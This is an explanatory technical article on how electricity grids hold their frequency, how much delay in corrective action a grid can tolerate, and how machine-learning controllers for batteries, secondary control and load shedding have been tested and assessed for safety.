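# Machine-learning controllers and grid frequency disturbances: how failures delay corrective action and how to assure safety

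## How a grid holds its frequency

The frequency of an electricity grid is the number of cycles its alternating current completes each second. The nominal value is 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. Operators work to keep the frequency very close to this value because it shows whether generation matches demand.

Most large power stations make electricity by turning a heavy rotor, and all the rotors on a connected grid turn in step. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), a training text from the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, therefore treats each connected grid as one large machine. The wires store almost no energy, so when customers draw more power than the turbines put in, the difference comes from the rotors' kinetic energy. The rotors slow down, and frequency falls. A surplus of power speeds them up and raises the frequency.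 An operator can therefore tell that the grid is short of power from a falling frequency, without tracking what each customer is using.

In a frequency disturbance, such an imbalance moves the frequency away from its nominal value. Corrective action is any change in generation, storage output or demand that removes the imbalance and stops the frequency from changing. Small imbalances occur throughout the day, but a sudden large one, most often from the loss of a generator, is dangerous. Power stations disconnect themselves at abnormal frequencies to avoid damage, which can deepen the original shortage, and NERC (2019) warns that widespread blackouts could follow.

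### Inertia and the rate of change

When a power station fails, the missing power comes at first, before anything has reacted, from energy stored in the machines that are still turning. This stored energy is the grid's inertia. The Western Interstate Energy Board (2016) stresses that inertia is a physical property of the connected machines, not a control action. Inertia sets how fast the frequency starts to fall, but it cannot stop the fall.

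Engineers express that speed as the rate of change of frequency, or RoCoF, in hertz per second. Just after the loss it is approximately

RoCoF = (lost power × nominal frequency) ÷ (2 × stored energy)

RoCoF doubles if the loss doubles or the inertia halves. In its *Frequency Risk and Control Report* (2025), NESO, the operator of Britain's grid, aims to keep RoCoF within 0.5 Hz per second if the grid loses the largest single source expected in future, 1,800 megawatts (MW). This requires 90 gigavolt-ampere-seconds (GVA.s) of stored energy after the loss, consistent with the formula: 1.8 × 50 ÷ (2 × 90) = 0.5. Losing the source would also remove roughly 12 GVA.s of inertia, so the grid would need 102 GVA.s beforehand.

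A rapid change in frequency is a hazard regardless of how low the frequency goes. Many small generators have relays that disconnect them when frequency changes too fast, because a rapid change can mean that the generator has been cut off from the main grid. Britain ran a programme to make these relays less sensitive, and most now trip at 1 Hz per second. NESO calculates that with 102 GVA.s of inertia, the grid would have to lose 3.3 gigawatts to reach that rate. Most of the small generators would then start to disconnect, and NESO expects this to cause a national power cut.

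### One lost power station, second by second

While inertia slows the fall in frequency, some demand shrinks by itself because motors wired directly to the grid turn more slowly and draw less power. Primary control starts within the first few seconds, as individual generators and other devices respond automatically to the frequency each measures locally. In a conventional power station, a governor detects that the machine has slowed and admits more steam, gas or water, which NERC compares to the cruise control in a car.

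Most governors follow a rule called droop, under which the change in output is proportional to the frequency deviation:

change in output ÷ full output = − (frequency deviation) ÷ (droop × nominal frequency)

A typical droop is 5%. On a 60 Hz grid, a governor with this setting would raise output by the generator's full capacity if frequency fell by 3 Hz, and by 2% of capacity if it fell by 0.06 Hz. Governors also do not respond to very small deviations, inside a range called the deadband, for which NERC gives 0.036 Hz as an example. A generator already at maximum output cannot produce more when frequency falls.

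The frequency reaches its lowest point, the nadir, when the extra generation and the reduced demand together equal the loss. In a typical record from the western North American grid, this happens about 10 seconds after the generator trips. Frequency then usually recovers a little and settles below nominal. It has to stay below nominal because droop supplies extra power only while the frequency is low. In NERC's worked example from Texas, the grid lost 759 MW and settled 0.118 Hz low. Governors had added about 581 MW, and frequency-sensitive demand had fallen by about 178 MW.

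Secondary control removes what is left of the deviation. NERC's *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012) marks the difference from primary control by where the decision comes from: a centralised system dispatches the generators, automatically or by hand. The automatic form is automatic generation control (AGC). In North America an AGC program works from a quantity called the area control error, which leaving aside small metering corrections is

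ACE = (actual − scheduled net export) − 10B × (actual − scheduled frequency)

B is a negative number, in MW per 0.1 Hz, that sets how much the area must help the wider grid when frequency changes. Suppose an area with B = −50 has arranged to import 300 MW but is importing 310 MW while frequency is 60.01 Hz. Its error is −10 + 5 = −5 MW, so it is generating 5 MW too little even though the grid as a whole is generating slightly too much.

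All this depends on remote measurements. North American control systems typically poll them every 2 to 6 seconds. The European equivalent runs on a cycle of 4 to 10 seconds, according to the *Load Frequency Control Annual Report 2024* (2025) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. A central controller may therefore have received only one or two rounds of measurements by the time frequency reaches its nadir. It is too slow to determine the depth of the first fall, but it can still do harm in the minutes afterwards.

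Next, operators call up manual reserve (tertiary control), which frees the automatic reserves for another disturbance. If the earlier layers fail to stop the fall in frequency, under-frequency load shedding (UFLS) is the last resort. When frequency drops below fixed thresholds, relays disconnect blocks of customers within seconds or fractions of a second, cutting demand to restore the balance.

The time frames below are NERC's, and the European names are those used by ENTSO-E. ENTSO-E's *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves* gives the corresponding older terms.

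| Layer | What acts | Time after the loss | European name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inertia | Rotating machines give up stored energy | 0–12 seconds | Inertia |
| Primary control | Governors and other local devices | Begins within seconds; mainly 10–60 seconds | Frequency containment reserves |
| Secondary control | Central computer, sometimes with manual dispatch | 1–10 minutes | Automatic frequency restoration reserves |
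| Manual reserve | Operators' instructions | 10 minutes to hours | Manual frequency restoration and replacement reserves |
| Load shedding | Relays that disconnect customers | As soon as frequency passes a threshold | Low-frequency demand disconnection (Britain) |

### The limits in Britain, continental Europe and North America

European law specifies how far grid frequency may deviate and for how long. ENTSO-E lists different parameters for Britain and the continent, although the two grids have the same nominal frequency.

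| | Britain | Continental Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Standard range | ±0.2 Hz | ±0.05 Hz |
| Largest momentary deviation | 0.8 Hz | 0.8 Hz |
| Largest deviation after settling | 0.5 Hz | 0.2 Hz |
| Time to return within ±0.5 Hz | 1 minute | Not used |
| Time to restore frequency | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |

Britain's values remain in its own legislation, under the heading *Frequency quality defining parameters referred to in Article 127*. The continental grid is much larger, so any one loss moves its frequency less, and its operators hold it to a tighter standard. Even so, its frequency was outside the standard range for 14,670 minutes in 2024, just within the yearly target of 15,000. ENTSO-E (2019) investigated a deviation in January 2019 and reported that it was the largest since 2006, when frequency had dropped to 49.0 Hz.

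Britain's statutory frequency limits are 49.5 and 50.5 Hz. Load shedding begins at 48.8 Hz and continues in stages down to 47.8 Hz. It has happened twice since the industry was privatised in 1990, on 27 May 2008 and on 9 August 2019. The second event affected over one million customers, according to *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2026 Authority Decision* (2026) by Ofgem, the energy regulator.

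Britain's security standard also requires NESO to prepare for particular failures. Ofgem (2026) says the standard defines a set of "secured events" and limits on their effects. If any of those events would breach a limit, NESO must change how it runs the grid beforehand to prevent the breach. NESO's policy covers the loss of any single generating unit or similar connection, along with the small generators whose relays would trip as a result. NESO does not pay to cover every combination of simultaneous losses.

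North America has four separate grids, and the same fault has very different effects on them. According to NERC's 2018 figures, losing 1,000 MW of generation would leave the frequency, once settled, about 0.05 Hz low on the Eastern grid, 0.07 Hz on the Western, 0.15 Hz in Texas and 0.17 Hz in Quebec. NERC's target for the typical size of one-minute frequency errors is also tighter in the East (0.018 Hz) than in Texas (0.030 Hz). If a controller tuned on one grid were moved to another, the same loss of power would change the frequency considerably more or less, so the safety argument made for the first grid would need to be re-examined.

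### What changes when inverters replace rotating machines

Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect through inverters, power electronics that produce alternating current by rapid switching. None of them couples a heavy rotor directly to the grid, so they add no physical inertia. As they displace conventional stations, the grid stores less kinetic energy and the same loss produces a higher RoCoF. ENTSO-E's *Updated Frequency Stability Analysis in Long Term Scenarios* (2023) examines what this would mean for continental Europe if its grid split into separate parts.

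Inverters can still respond to frequency, some very quickly, but they do it by measuring, calculating and then adjusting their output. NERC writes that such equipment can emulate inertia and governor action "to varying degrees of success". An inverter's response depends on its software, whereas a spinning rotor gives up energy because it is slowing down, which no software fault can prevent.

In Britain, NESO used to keep at least 140 GVA.s of inertia on the grid. It lowered that minimum to 120 GVA.s in two steps during 2024, and its 2025 report proposed 102 GVA.s. The motive is partly to save money, since NESO estimates that meeting the minimum costs £455 million a year at 140 GVA.s and £101 million at 102 GVA.s. A fast automatic service called Dynamic Containment, which batteries are well suited to provide, takes the place of the missing inertia.

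In NESO's modelling, lower inertia barely reduces safety. The model predicts that frequency will fall to 48.8 Hz about once in 26 years at either level of inertia. When NESO re-ran a disturbance from December 2023 with 102 GVA.s of inertia instead of the actual 172, the nadir was only 0.026 Hz lower. Independent experts who examined NESO's report thought its general approach sound but noted a lack of detailed validation and a simplified treatment of frequency, according to Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025: independent review*. Lower inertia has so little effect in the model because Dynamic Containment makes up the difference, which it can do only if it arrives on time and in the right amount.

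### From fixed rules to learned ones

The automatic layers that NERC, ENTSO-E and NESO describe are conventional automation that follows rules engineers wrote, whereas a learned controller acquires its rule through training.

In machine learning, a training program adjusts the numerical parameters of a piece of software until it fits a set of data or scores well on some measure. No programmer writes out the resulting rule. Most learned controllers are neural networks, which are mathematical functions built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by different weights, adds the results, and passes the total through a fixed curve. The weights are the parameters that training adjusts, and even a small network may have thousands.

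In reinforcement learning (RL), the controller learns by trial and error, usually in a simulated grid. It takes an action, such as raising a battery's output, and receives a numerical reward, which might be higher the closer frequency stays to nominal. Over many simulated disturbances, training adjusts the network's weights to favour actions that led to higher rewards. Imitation learning instead trains the network to reproduce examples of good decisions, which might come from a human operator or from an optimisation program too slow to use in real time.

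A droop rule has one input and one slope, so an engineer can draw it, read off its output at 49.3 Hz, and see that it never pushes the wrong way. But that one slope has to serve every condition, whether the grid has plenty of inertia or very little. The reason to want a learned controller is that it can take in frequency, RoCoF, the charge left in a battery and the flows on nearby lines, and respond differently to the same dip on a windy night and a winter evening. However, engineers can't tell how it will behave by reading its weights, and good performance in training doesn't guarantee good performance in conditions that training left out. Engineers call a difference between the two sets of conditions distribution shift. It is a difficult problem here because the disturbances that matter most are so rare. Two episodes of load shedding in more than thirty years provide too little training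 data, so the severe cases have to be simulated, and the controller learns from any errors in the simulation.

The software that should correct a disturbance can act late, act wrongly or fail to act. Suppose a battery is supposed to add 100 MW after a power station fails. If its controller responds three seconds late, the grid goes without that 100 MW for three seconds, while frequency is falling fastest. If the controller charges the battery at 100 MW instead of discharging it, the grid is 200 MW worse off than planned. If it does nothing, the other layers have to supply the 100 MW, and the time available depends on how much inertia is left.

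## Calculating how much delay the grid can tolerate

An engineer can calculate the time available for corrective action from the physics of a spinning rotor. A rotor with moment of inertia J, turning at speed ω, stores kinetic energy E = ½Jω². After a loss of power P, and until corrective action begins, E falls at the rate P. Differentiating E gives Jω × dω/dt = −P. Since Jω equals 2E ÷ ω,

dω/dt = −P × ω ÷ (2E)

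Frequency is proportional to rotor speed, so the same relation holds for frequency. Once corrective action begins, the rotors have to cover only the part of the loss that the response R(t) has not yet replaced. For small deviations around the nominal frequency f₀, this gives

(2E ÷ f₀) × df/dt = R(t) − P

Engineers call this the swing equation. Badesa, Teng and Strbac (2019) use it in this form in *Pricing inertia and Frequency Response with diverse dynamics* to calculate how much inertia and fast response an operator should buy. At the instant of the loss, R is zero, so the equation reduces to the earlier formula for the initial RoCoF, f₀ × P ÷ (2E). No controller can improve this initial value because none has acted yet, but a late response does lower the nadir.

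### A worked example

This example uses a 50 Hz grid that stores 100 gigawatt-seconds (GW·s) and loses 1 GW of generation. The stored energy is close to the 102 GVA.s minimum that NESO proposed for Britain (1 GVA.s in NESO's reports is the same amount of energy as 1 GW·s). In its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2025), Ofgem told NESO not to adopt that minimum yet and to supply clearer evidence, including validation of its simulations.

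The initial RoCoF is 50 × 1 ÷ (2 × 100) = 0.25 Hz per second. If the response starts 0.5 seconds after the loss and then rises steadily to 1.2 GW over 5 seconds, it grows by 0.24 GW per second. It matches the 1 GW loss after 1 ÷ 0.24 = 4.17 seconds of ramping, so the nadir comes 4.67 seconds after the loss.

By then the rotors have lost 0.5 GW·s of energy before the response started (1 GW for 0.5 seconds) and another 2.08 GW·s during the ramp, as the shortfall shrank steadily from 1 GW to zero (½ × 1 × 4.17). Each gigawatt-second lost lowers frequency by f₀ ÷ (2E) = 0.25 Hz, so the total of 2.58 GW·s lowers it by 0.65 Hz, to a nadir of about 49.35 Hz. The condition that Badesa and colleagues derive for a delayed ramp gives the same figure. Real governors follow a droop rule rather than a straight ramp, but Badesa, Teng and Strbac (2019), in *Optimal Portfolio of Distinct Frequency Response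 Services in Low-Inertia Systems*, argue that a suitably chosen ramp is a conservative approximation.

Britain's load-shedding threshold, 48.8 Hz, is 1.2 Hz below nominal. The rotors can give up 4.8 GW·s before frequency gets there, and the planned response uses 2.58 of it. What remains would cover a 1 GW shortfall for about 2.2 seconds. That is the time budget, the longest extra delay that keeps frequency above the limit. In general,

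time budget = (permitted fall ÷ initial RoCoF) − planned start time − lost power ÷ (2 × ramp rate)

which here is 4.8 − 0.5 − 2.08 = 2.2 seconds. Every further second of delay lowers the nadir by the full 0.25 Hz, because the whole 1 GW is missing for that second.

The same loss and the same response give very different budgets at other levels of inertia:

| Stored energy | Initial RoCoF | Nadir with no malfunction | Time budget to 48.8 Hz |
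|---|---|---|---|
| 150 GW·s | 0.17 Hz/s | 49.57 Hz | 4.6 s |
| 100 GW·s | 0.25 Hz/s | 49.35 Hz | 2.2 s |
| 75 GW·s | 0.33 Hz/s | 49.14 Hz | 1.0 s |
| 50 GW·s | 0.50 Hz/s | 48.71 Hz | None |

The delay budget reaches zero when inertia falls to about 54 GW·s. At 50 GW·s, frequency falls below the load-shedding threshold even if every device works as planned. The budget shrinks faster than inertia does because the planned response takes just as long when inertia is low. A controller approved with a two-second delay tolerance at 100 GW·s would be unsafe at 75 GW·s, so engineers have to specify the inertia for which an approval holds.

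### Choosing the starting point and the limit

The 2.2-second figure is also based on the disturbance starting at exactly 50 Hz and on 48.8 Hz being an acceptable minimum. Bell (2026), in *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions*, reports that NESO's modelling starts from 49.85 Hz, and that frequency was above this level 99.4% of the time between January and November 2025. Starting there reduces the tolerable delay in the worked example to 1.6 seconds. Bell also suggests that 49.0 Hz might be a useful level to watch, because load-shedding relays vary in how they measure and act. Starting at 49.85 Hz and using 49.0 Hz as the minimum reduces the tolerable delay to about 0.8 seconds.

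Stricter limits shorten the tolerable delay further. Britain permits a momentary deviation of at most 0.8 Hz, which puts the limit at 49.2 Hz. The tolerable delay is then 0.6 seconds if frequency starts at 50 Hz, and almost zero if it starts at 49.85 Hz. The same controller on the same grid can have 2.2 seconds or almost none, depending on the starting frequency and the limit, so a safety case that quotes a tolerable delay should include both.

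A learned controller will seldom command the entire response, and its share of the response matters as much as its delay. Suppose it runs batteries that provide 0.3 GW of the 1.2 GW response, and only those batteries start 2.2 seconds late. The nadir is then about 49.24 Hz, 0.11 Hz lower than planned. If the whole response were 2.2 seconds late, the nadir would be 0.55 Hz lower than planned.

If the batteries never respond, the remaining 0.9 GW of response cannot match the 1 GW loss, so in this model frequency never stops falling. It falls slowly once the other devices have finished ramping, and reaches 48.8 Hz about 21 seconds after the loss. An engineer could use that time to bring in the missing 0.1 GW from somewhere else. The example had 0.2 GW of response to spare, so a controller with a share below that could fail completely without causing this continuous fall in frequency.

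### What the swing equation leaves out

The largest omission is probably load damping, the fall in demand as motors slow down. In *Optimal Portfolio*, Badesa and colleagues ignore it because they expect it to shrink as more loads use power electronics. Other models, such as the one in *Grid Frequency Stability Support Potential of Data Center* (2025), include it as an extra term in the swing equation.

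Damping can greatly increase the time budget. Suppose, for illustration, that the example grid is supplying 30 GW and that demand falls by 1% for every 1% fall in frequency. The nadir rises from 49.35 to about 49.55 Hz, and the time budget grows from 2.2 seconds to more than 7. The slow fall in the battery example would also stop. The simple calculation could therefore be much too pessimistic. However, the operator doesn't control damping and has to estimate it from records of past disturbances, so a safety case should count only as much damping as those records support.

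Some of the inertia is similarly uncertain because it comes from customers' machines. Badesa and colleagues treat that part as a forecast with a random error and require the limits to hold with a chosen probability. NESO appears to use a single factor for all conditions. Bell thinks this is unlikely to be accurate, although a deliberately low value would be reasonable if evidence supported it. In the worked example, overestimating the stored energy by 10 GW·s would overstate the time budget by almost half a second.

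The equation also assumes a single frequency for the entire grid. *Challenges and opportunities of inertia estimation and forecasting in low-inertia power systems* (2020) describes this as a theoretical quantity, an average of the generators' frequencies weighted by their inertia. For a while after a real loss, frequency and RoCoF differ slightly from place to place. Relays and controllers act on local measurements, so load shedding can start in one region and not in another. A controller can also get a misleading RoCoF if it measures over too short a period. *Probabilistic Scheduling of UFLS to Secure Credible Contingencies in Low Inertia Systems* (2021) notes that relays need several cycles to measure frequency accurately. Those cycles take up part of the half-second before the response starts.

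Of the things the calculation omits, further trips are the most likely to make it too optimistic. Local jumps in voltage can disconnect small generators even where the average frequency is changing slowly. If another 0.2 GW tripped at the start of the worked example, the nadir would be 49.1 Hz and the budget 1.0 second, so a 20% larger loss would cut the budget by more than half. Bell also questions whether Britain's load shedding, as now configured, would prevent a collapse on a low-inertia grid, because the relays would disconnect small generators along with the customers. If he is right, 48.8 Hz is a poor planning limit.

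The single-frequency model is still useful. NESO's version closely reproduced at least one recorded disturbance, from a day with 276 GVA.s of inertia. Bell considers such models valuable for a quick first assessment, provided engineers choose cautious values for whatever the model cannot represent and check them against detailed simulations or measurements.

### How steady delay makes frequency oscillate

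A time budget covers one delay after one loss. A controller that always acts on old information can also do harm by overcorrecting, even if each delay is short. It keeps adding power after frequency has recovered, which pushes frequency too high. It then detects the excess late and removes too much power. If the delay is long enough, each swing is larger than the one before.

Control engineers find the delay limit by tracing a small, regular swing around the loop, from measurement to action and back to measurement. The loop amplifies slow swings and weakens fast ones. The crossover frequency is the rate of swing, in radians per second, at which the returning correction is as large as the original swing. It describes how fast the controller works and is unrelated to the grid's 50 Hz. The phase margin is how much later in the cycle the correction could arrive before it reinforced the swing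 instead of opposing it.

A pure delay of τ seconds leaves the size of a swing unchanged. It shifts a swing of rate ω by an angle of ω × τ. The loop reaches its limit when this shift uses up the phase margin at the crossover frequency, so

delay margin = phase margin in radians ÷ crossover frequency

For a phase margin of 60 degrees (1.05 radians) and a crossover frequency of 0.5 radians per second, the delay margin is 2.1 seconds. A full swing at that frequency takes 12.6 seconds, and 60 degrees is a sixth of a swing. The delay margin is close to the 2.2-second time budget only by coincidence, since the time budget depends on how much generation the grid has lost and the delay margin does not.

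A faster controller tolerates less delay. If an engineer doubled the crossover frequency to 1 radian per second and kept the same phase margin, the delay margin would halve to about 1 second. Training that rewards only quick correction could therefore produce a controller that does well in a simulator that omits delays but oscillates on a real network.

Swings take longer to die away as the delay approaches the margin, so the delay needs to stay well below it. The formula also assumes a constant delay and a linear controller, one whose output doubles when its input doubles. A neural network may react gently near 50 Hz and sharply at 49.3 Hz. If so, a delay within the margin calculated for small deviations could still destabilize the grid during a large one.

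### Delayed signals on a simulated 37-bus grid

Lou, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing and Mitigating Impact of Time Delay Attack*, tested secondary control for both kinds of harm. They studied deliberate delays, but the grid reacts the same way to accidental ones. They simulated a 60 Hz test grid with three areas and 37 buses (the points where lines, generators and customers connect). Every 4 seconds, a conventional AGC program sent each area's control error to its power stations. At each station, an integrating controller added up the errors over time and multiplied the sum by a gain, k, to set the generator's output. The researchers delayed the signals by a fixed number of seconds and changed the load 20 seconds after the delay began.

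They judged each case on both stability and safety. The grid is stable if its deviations stay bounded when disturbances are bounded. It is safe if it also stays within set limits, which here meant a frequency within 0.5 Hz of nominal and no line above its capacity. An unstable grid is always unsafe, but a stable one can still breach a limit on its first swing after a disturbance.

Stability depended on the delay and the total load. Across 7,900 combinations, the longest tolerable delay was 6 seconds at a load of 600 MW and only 2 seconds at 1,000 MW. Changing the load by up to 10% in either direction, or spreading it differently over the grid, made no difference. Safety was more complicated, as the results for a total load of 800 MW show:

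| Sudden change in load | Delay of 0, 1 or 2 s | Delay of 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| −80 MW | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| −40 MW | Safe | Unsafe |
| None | Safe | Unsafe |
| +40 MW | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| +80 MW | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Delay affected whether the grid stayed within its limits only in the two cases with little or no change in load. In the other three, the grid breached a limit even when signals arrived on time, so testing only severe disturbances would have made delay look harmless.

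The paper's numbers are not fully consistent. At 795 MW, it gives the longest tolerable delay as 2 seconds in one place and 3 seconds in another. With a 3-second delay and no change in load, the grid took 944 seconds to breach a limit, although each simulation's stated length was 300 seconds. A slowly growing oscillation can look stable in a short run, which might explain the disagreement. Repeat tests should run much longer than the first few swings.

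### Detecting and correcting an unsafe delay

An operator who discovers a delay needs to know quickly whether it is dangerous. One detailed simulation of the 37-bus grid took 138 seconds on a 28-core server, and the grid could leave its safe range in less than two minutes. Lou and colleagues therefore ran thousands of simulations in advance under random conditions and used 11,000 labelled results to train a small neural network. The network classifies the grid as safe or unsafe in about 0.03 milliseconds, based on the total load, its distribution, the change in load and the measured delay. The network monitors the grid, while the frequency controller remains conventional.

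On 7,000 further cases, the network usually misclassified fewer than 5% of the unsafe cases as safe and fewer than 5% of the safe cases as unsafe. First checking stability against a precalculated boundary reduced the number of missed unsafe cases by up to 1%, and assessing each load change several times reduced it further. These results are good for a screening tool, but an error rate of a few per cent is too high for the network to be the only protection against load shedding. The method also assumes that the delay stays constant, and it needs synchronised clocks so that the receiver can calculate each signal's age from its timestamp.

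When the classifier signals danger, the defence first lowers the gain k, which makes secondary control slower but more tolerant of delay. If the lowest permitted gain is not enough, it also disconnects customers. In an extended version of the paper, Lou and colleagues tested this with a load of 1,000 MW and a 4-second delay. After a 5% change in load, lowering k from 10 to 5 kept the grid safe. After an 8% change, the defence also had to shed 10% of the load.

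Some false alarms did more harm than others. In one, the defence needlessly lowered the gain k from 10 to 8, and frequency took slightly longer to settle. In another, it disconnected 8% of the load after a change of only 0.5%. Lou and colleagues regard false alarms as a minor concern, partly because frequency settled sooner in the second case. That view probably understates the harm to customers who lost their supply, and it would be sensible to require stronger evidence for shedding load than for lowering a gain.

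The extended paper also applies the method to a simulated thermal power station with two control loops. There, the shortest delay that made the station unstable did depend on the disturbance, ranging from 12 to 17 seconds at one power setting. Lou and colleagues attribute this to the station being nonlinear. Neural networks are also nonlinear, so engineers should measure a learned controller's delay margin with disturbances of different sizes and use the smallest result.

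## Deciding where a learned controller acts

The time a learned controller has to act depends on where it is used. A battery inverter has to respond within about a second of a loss of generation, while a program that sets tomorrow's reserves can run for an hour. Learned systems also differ in how much authority they have. A closed-loop system changes equipment settings without a person's approval, and the effect on the grid feeds back into its next input. An advisory tool recommends an action that an operator can reject, and a forecast only supplies a number to people or other software. The same neural network could fill any of these roles, so a safety case has to state what its output connects to.

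| Place | Inputs | Output | Time scale | What it can command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Droop in an inverter or battery | Local frequency, RoCoF, battery charge | Power setting of one device | Fractions of a second to seconds | One device, though many may run the same software |
| Secondary control | Area control error, generator outputs, flows between areas | Set-points for power stations and storage | A new command every 2–10 seconds | Every generator under central control |
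| Load shedding | Power flows, or local frequency and voltage | Which customers to disconnect, and when | Fractions of a second to several seconds | Circuit breakers that supply customers |
| Reserve setting | Generator schedules, weather, inertia | Amount of reserve or minimum inertia | Minutes to a day ahead | Nothing directly, but it changes what is available later |

### Droop curves in inverters and batteries

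A conventional droop rule changes an inverter's power in proportion to the frequency deviation. A learned version replaces that rule with a small neural network in the inverter's software, so the response no longer has to be proportional. It still measures frequency locally, so it needs no communication link. For example, a 100 MW battery with ordinary droop that reaches full output at a deviation of 0.5 Hz would give 20 MW at 0.1 Hz. A learned curve might give only 5 MW at 0.1 Hz and all 100 MW at 0.3 Hz. The battery would then respond less to everyday deviations and more to a serious disturbance.

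The bend makes the learned curve steeper between 0.1 and 0.3 Hz, where it adds power at 475 MW per hertz, compared with 200 for the straight line. A steeper response raises the crossover frequency, which usually shortens the delay the loop can tolerate. Some researchers therefore build stability conditions into the training. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) does this for microgrids, which are small grids that can run separately from the main one.

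One faulty battery does limited harm, but a manufacturer may install the same neural network in thousands of inverters, which would then all make the same mistake at once. If 900 MW of batteries charged at full power when they should have discharged, the grid would be 1,800 MW worse off than planned, which is as large as the biggest single loss NESO prepares for.

### Secondary control

In secondary control, an RL agent either replaces the AGC program or adjusts its gains. *Data-driven Under Frequency Load Shedding Using Reinforcement Learning* (Justin and Paternain, 2024) cites an RL approach to AGC from 2002, so the idea is more than twenty years old. Recent variants add quantum computing, which is unlikely to make the controller easier to approve. Examples are *Quantum Machine Learning for Secondary Frequency Control* (2025) and *Quantum-Accelerated Deep Reinforcement Learning for Frequency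 Regulation Enhancement* (2025).

*Machine learning of power grid frequency dynamics and control* (Kruse, 2023) describes conventional secondary control as typically an integral controller. It reacts only to errors that have already built up. Learning could help here because some deviations are predictable. European power stations change output in steps at the start of each trading interval, while demand changes smoothly. Frequency therefore tends to jump up around the hour in the morning, when demand is rising, and to drop at night. A learned controller could start adjusting power stations' output before the jump. It could also give the first part of a correction to batteries and leave the rest to slower steam plants.

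An error at this layer grows slowly but can become very large, because one program directs many power stations. An agent that moved total output 20 MW the wrong way every 4 seconds would create a 300 MW error within a minute. Primary control would cover the difference, which would partly hide the mistake and leave less reserve for the next disturbance. Still, operators would have a minute or more to notice the problem and switch back to the conventional program, far longer than with a faulty inverter.

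### Predicting the fall before load shedding

Justin and Paternain argue that conventional load shedding cuts too much or too little because its relays shed fixed blocks of load regardless of the size of the disturbance. The relays may also cut load far from the fault and overload transmission lines. Learned controllers are designed to improve on this by choosing where to cut load and how much, or by predicting that frequency will fall and acting before it reaches the relays' threshold.

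*Power system frequency monitoring and emergency control with neural ordinary differential equations* (Karacelebi and Cremer, 2025) describes a controller that acts on predictions. Its neural network takes frequency, voltage, phase angle and power at a single substation and outputs how fast each is changing. A numerical solver uses these rates to predict the four quantities over the next half-minute. No training set can include every possible disturbance, so once frequency has moved 0.1 Hz from nominal, the software retrains the network on the disturbance in progress. The software triggers an emergency action when ten successive versions of the network have matched the measurements to within 0.1 Hz and the latest one predicts that frequency will cross the limit.

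They tested this on a simulated 60 Hz grid with 39 buses. After the grid lost 600 MW of its 3,845 MW of generation, starting a battery early kept frequency above the load-shedding threshold. When the battery started only at the threshold, relays disconnected 50 MW of customer demand. After a more severe loss of 1,000 MW, the trigger opened two transmission lines and cut off an area with 1,300 MW of demand. This kept the rest of the grid from collapsing, but a false trigger would have cut off the same area unnecessarily.

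The predicted nadir was wrong by 0.3 Hz on average, and by 0.8 Hz when the grid was heavily loaded and had no wind power. In the 100 GW·s worked example, the planned nadir was 0.55 Hz above Britain's load-shedding threshold, so an average error would take up more than half that margin.

The method's speed is also a problem. It took about 8.4 seconds to collect measurements, 4.95 for training and 3.47 for checking. In the worked example, frequency reached its nadir after 4.67 seconds, so the method as tested would be too late on such a grid. It could work with shorter windows or on a grid where frequency falls more slowly. Karacelebi and Cremer also tested the method on real measurements from TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, but the frequency in them stayed between about 49.98 and 50.03 Hz. This test shows that the method can cope with noisy data, but not how it would perform in a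 real emergency.

### A load-shedding agent as a decision process

To use reinforcement learning, an engineer first has to write the task as a Markov decision process. At each step k the agent receives a state sₖ, which describes the grid, and chooses an action aₖ according to its policy π. The grid moves to a new state that depends only on the current state and action, and the agent receives a reward rₖ. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total

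J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

Justin and Paternain wrote load shedding in this form for a simulated grid with 68 buses and 16 generators:

- State: the active and reactive power at every generator and load, 136 numbers in all. Frequency is not among them.
- Action: a yes or no for each of seven large loads, where yes disconnects 5% of that load. This gives 128 possible actions at each step.
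- Reward: minus the power shed, plus a bonus λ if the new state is safe.
- End: the process stops when the state is safe or after four steps, so no load loses more than 20%.

In this set-up, a state counts as safe if frequency would stay between 59.5 and 60.5 Hz after each of a chosen set of short circuits on transmission lines. The agent disconnects customers until the state is safe. Unlike a relay, it doesn't respond to a frequency that is already falling, and the faults don't include the sudden loss of a power station. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about the disturbances that most often lead to load shedding.

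The training loop uses a method called soft actor-critic:

1. The training program picks one of 3,410 unsafe operating points.
2. A neural network called the actor receives the state and chooses which loads to cut, with some randomness so that it tries alternatives.
3. A safety check labels the new state safe or unsafe, and the program stores the state, action, reward and next state.
4. Two more networks, the critics, estimate the long-run value of each action. The program adjusts them to bring their estimates closer to the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state. It uses two critics to guard against overestimates.
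5. The program adjusts the actor towards actions that the critics rate highly.

The loop ran for 10,000 episodes. With no bonus (λ = 0), the trained agent made 55.5% of 100 unsafe test cases safe in full simulation, on average over several training runs. With a bonus of 20, it made 92.2% safe but shed about twice as much load. Justin and Paternain deliberately formulated the problem to require less than perfect safety, because demanding safety in every case might be too ambitious. The bonus rewards safety but does not guarantee it, and around eight cases in 100 remained unsafe even at the highest bonus. It is unclear how many of those a better choice of loads could have made safe within the limit of four steps.

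### Training against a substitute for the simulator

The safety check in step 3 is the slow part because a full simulation has to solve the grid's equations for every fault. Training that way took 7,524 minutes, more than five days. Justin and Paternain replaced the simulation with a classifier, a model trained on 9,950 simulated operating points to label a state safe or unsafe. The fastest type of classifier cut training to about 44 minutes. Using a classifier also cut the running time after training from 1,171 seconds to between 5 and 9, apparently for all 100 test cases together.

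They compared five types of classifier, each with a bonus of 10, and then checked the resulting agents against the full simulation:

| Safety check used in training | Accuracy of the check | Cases made safe, according to that check | Cases made safe, according to full simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full simulation | Not applicable | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| Decision tree | 93.7% | 86.4% | 83.8% |
| Support vector machine | 95.8% | 85.4% | 83.6% |
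| Ordinary neural network | 94.8% | 86.4% | 91.2% |
| Convolutional neural network | 98.4% | 82.0% | 76.0% |
| Graph neural network | 94.2% | 88.5% | 89.6% |
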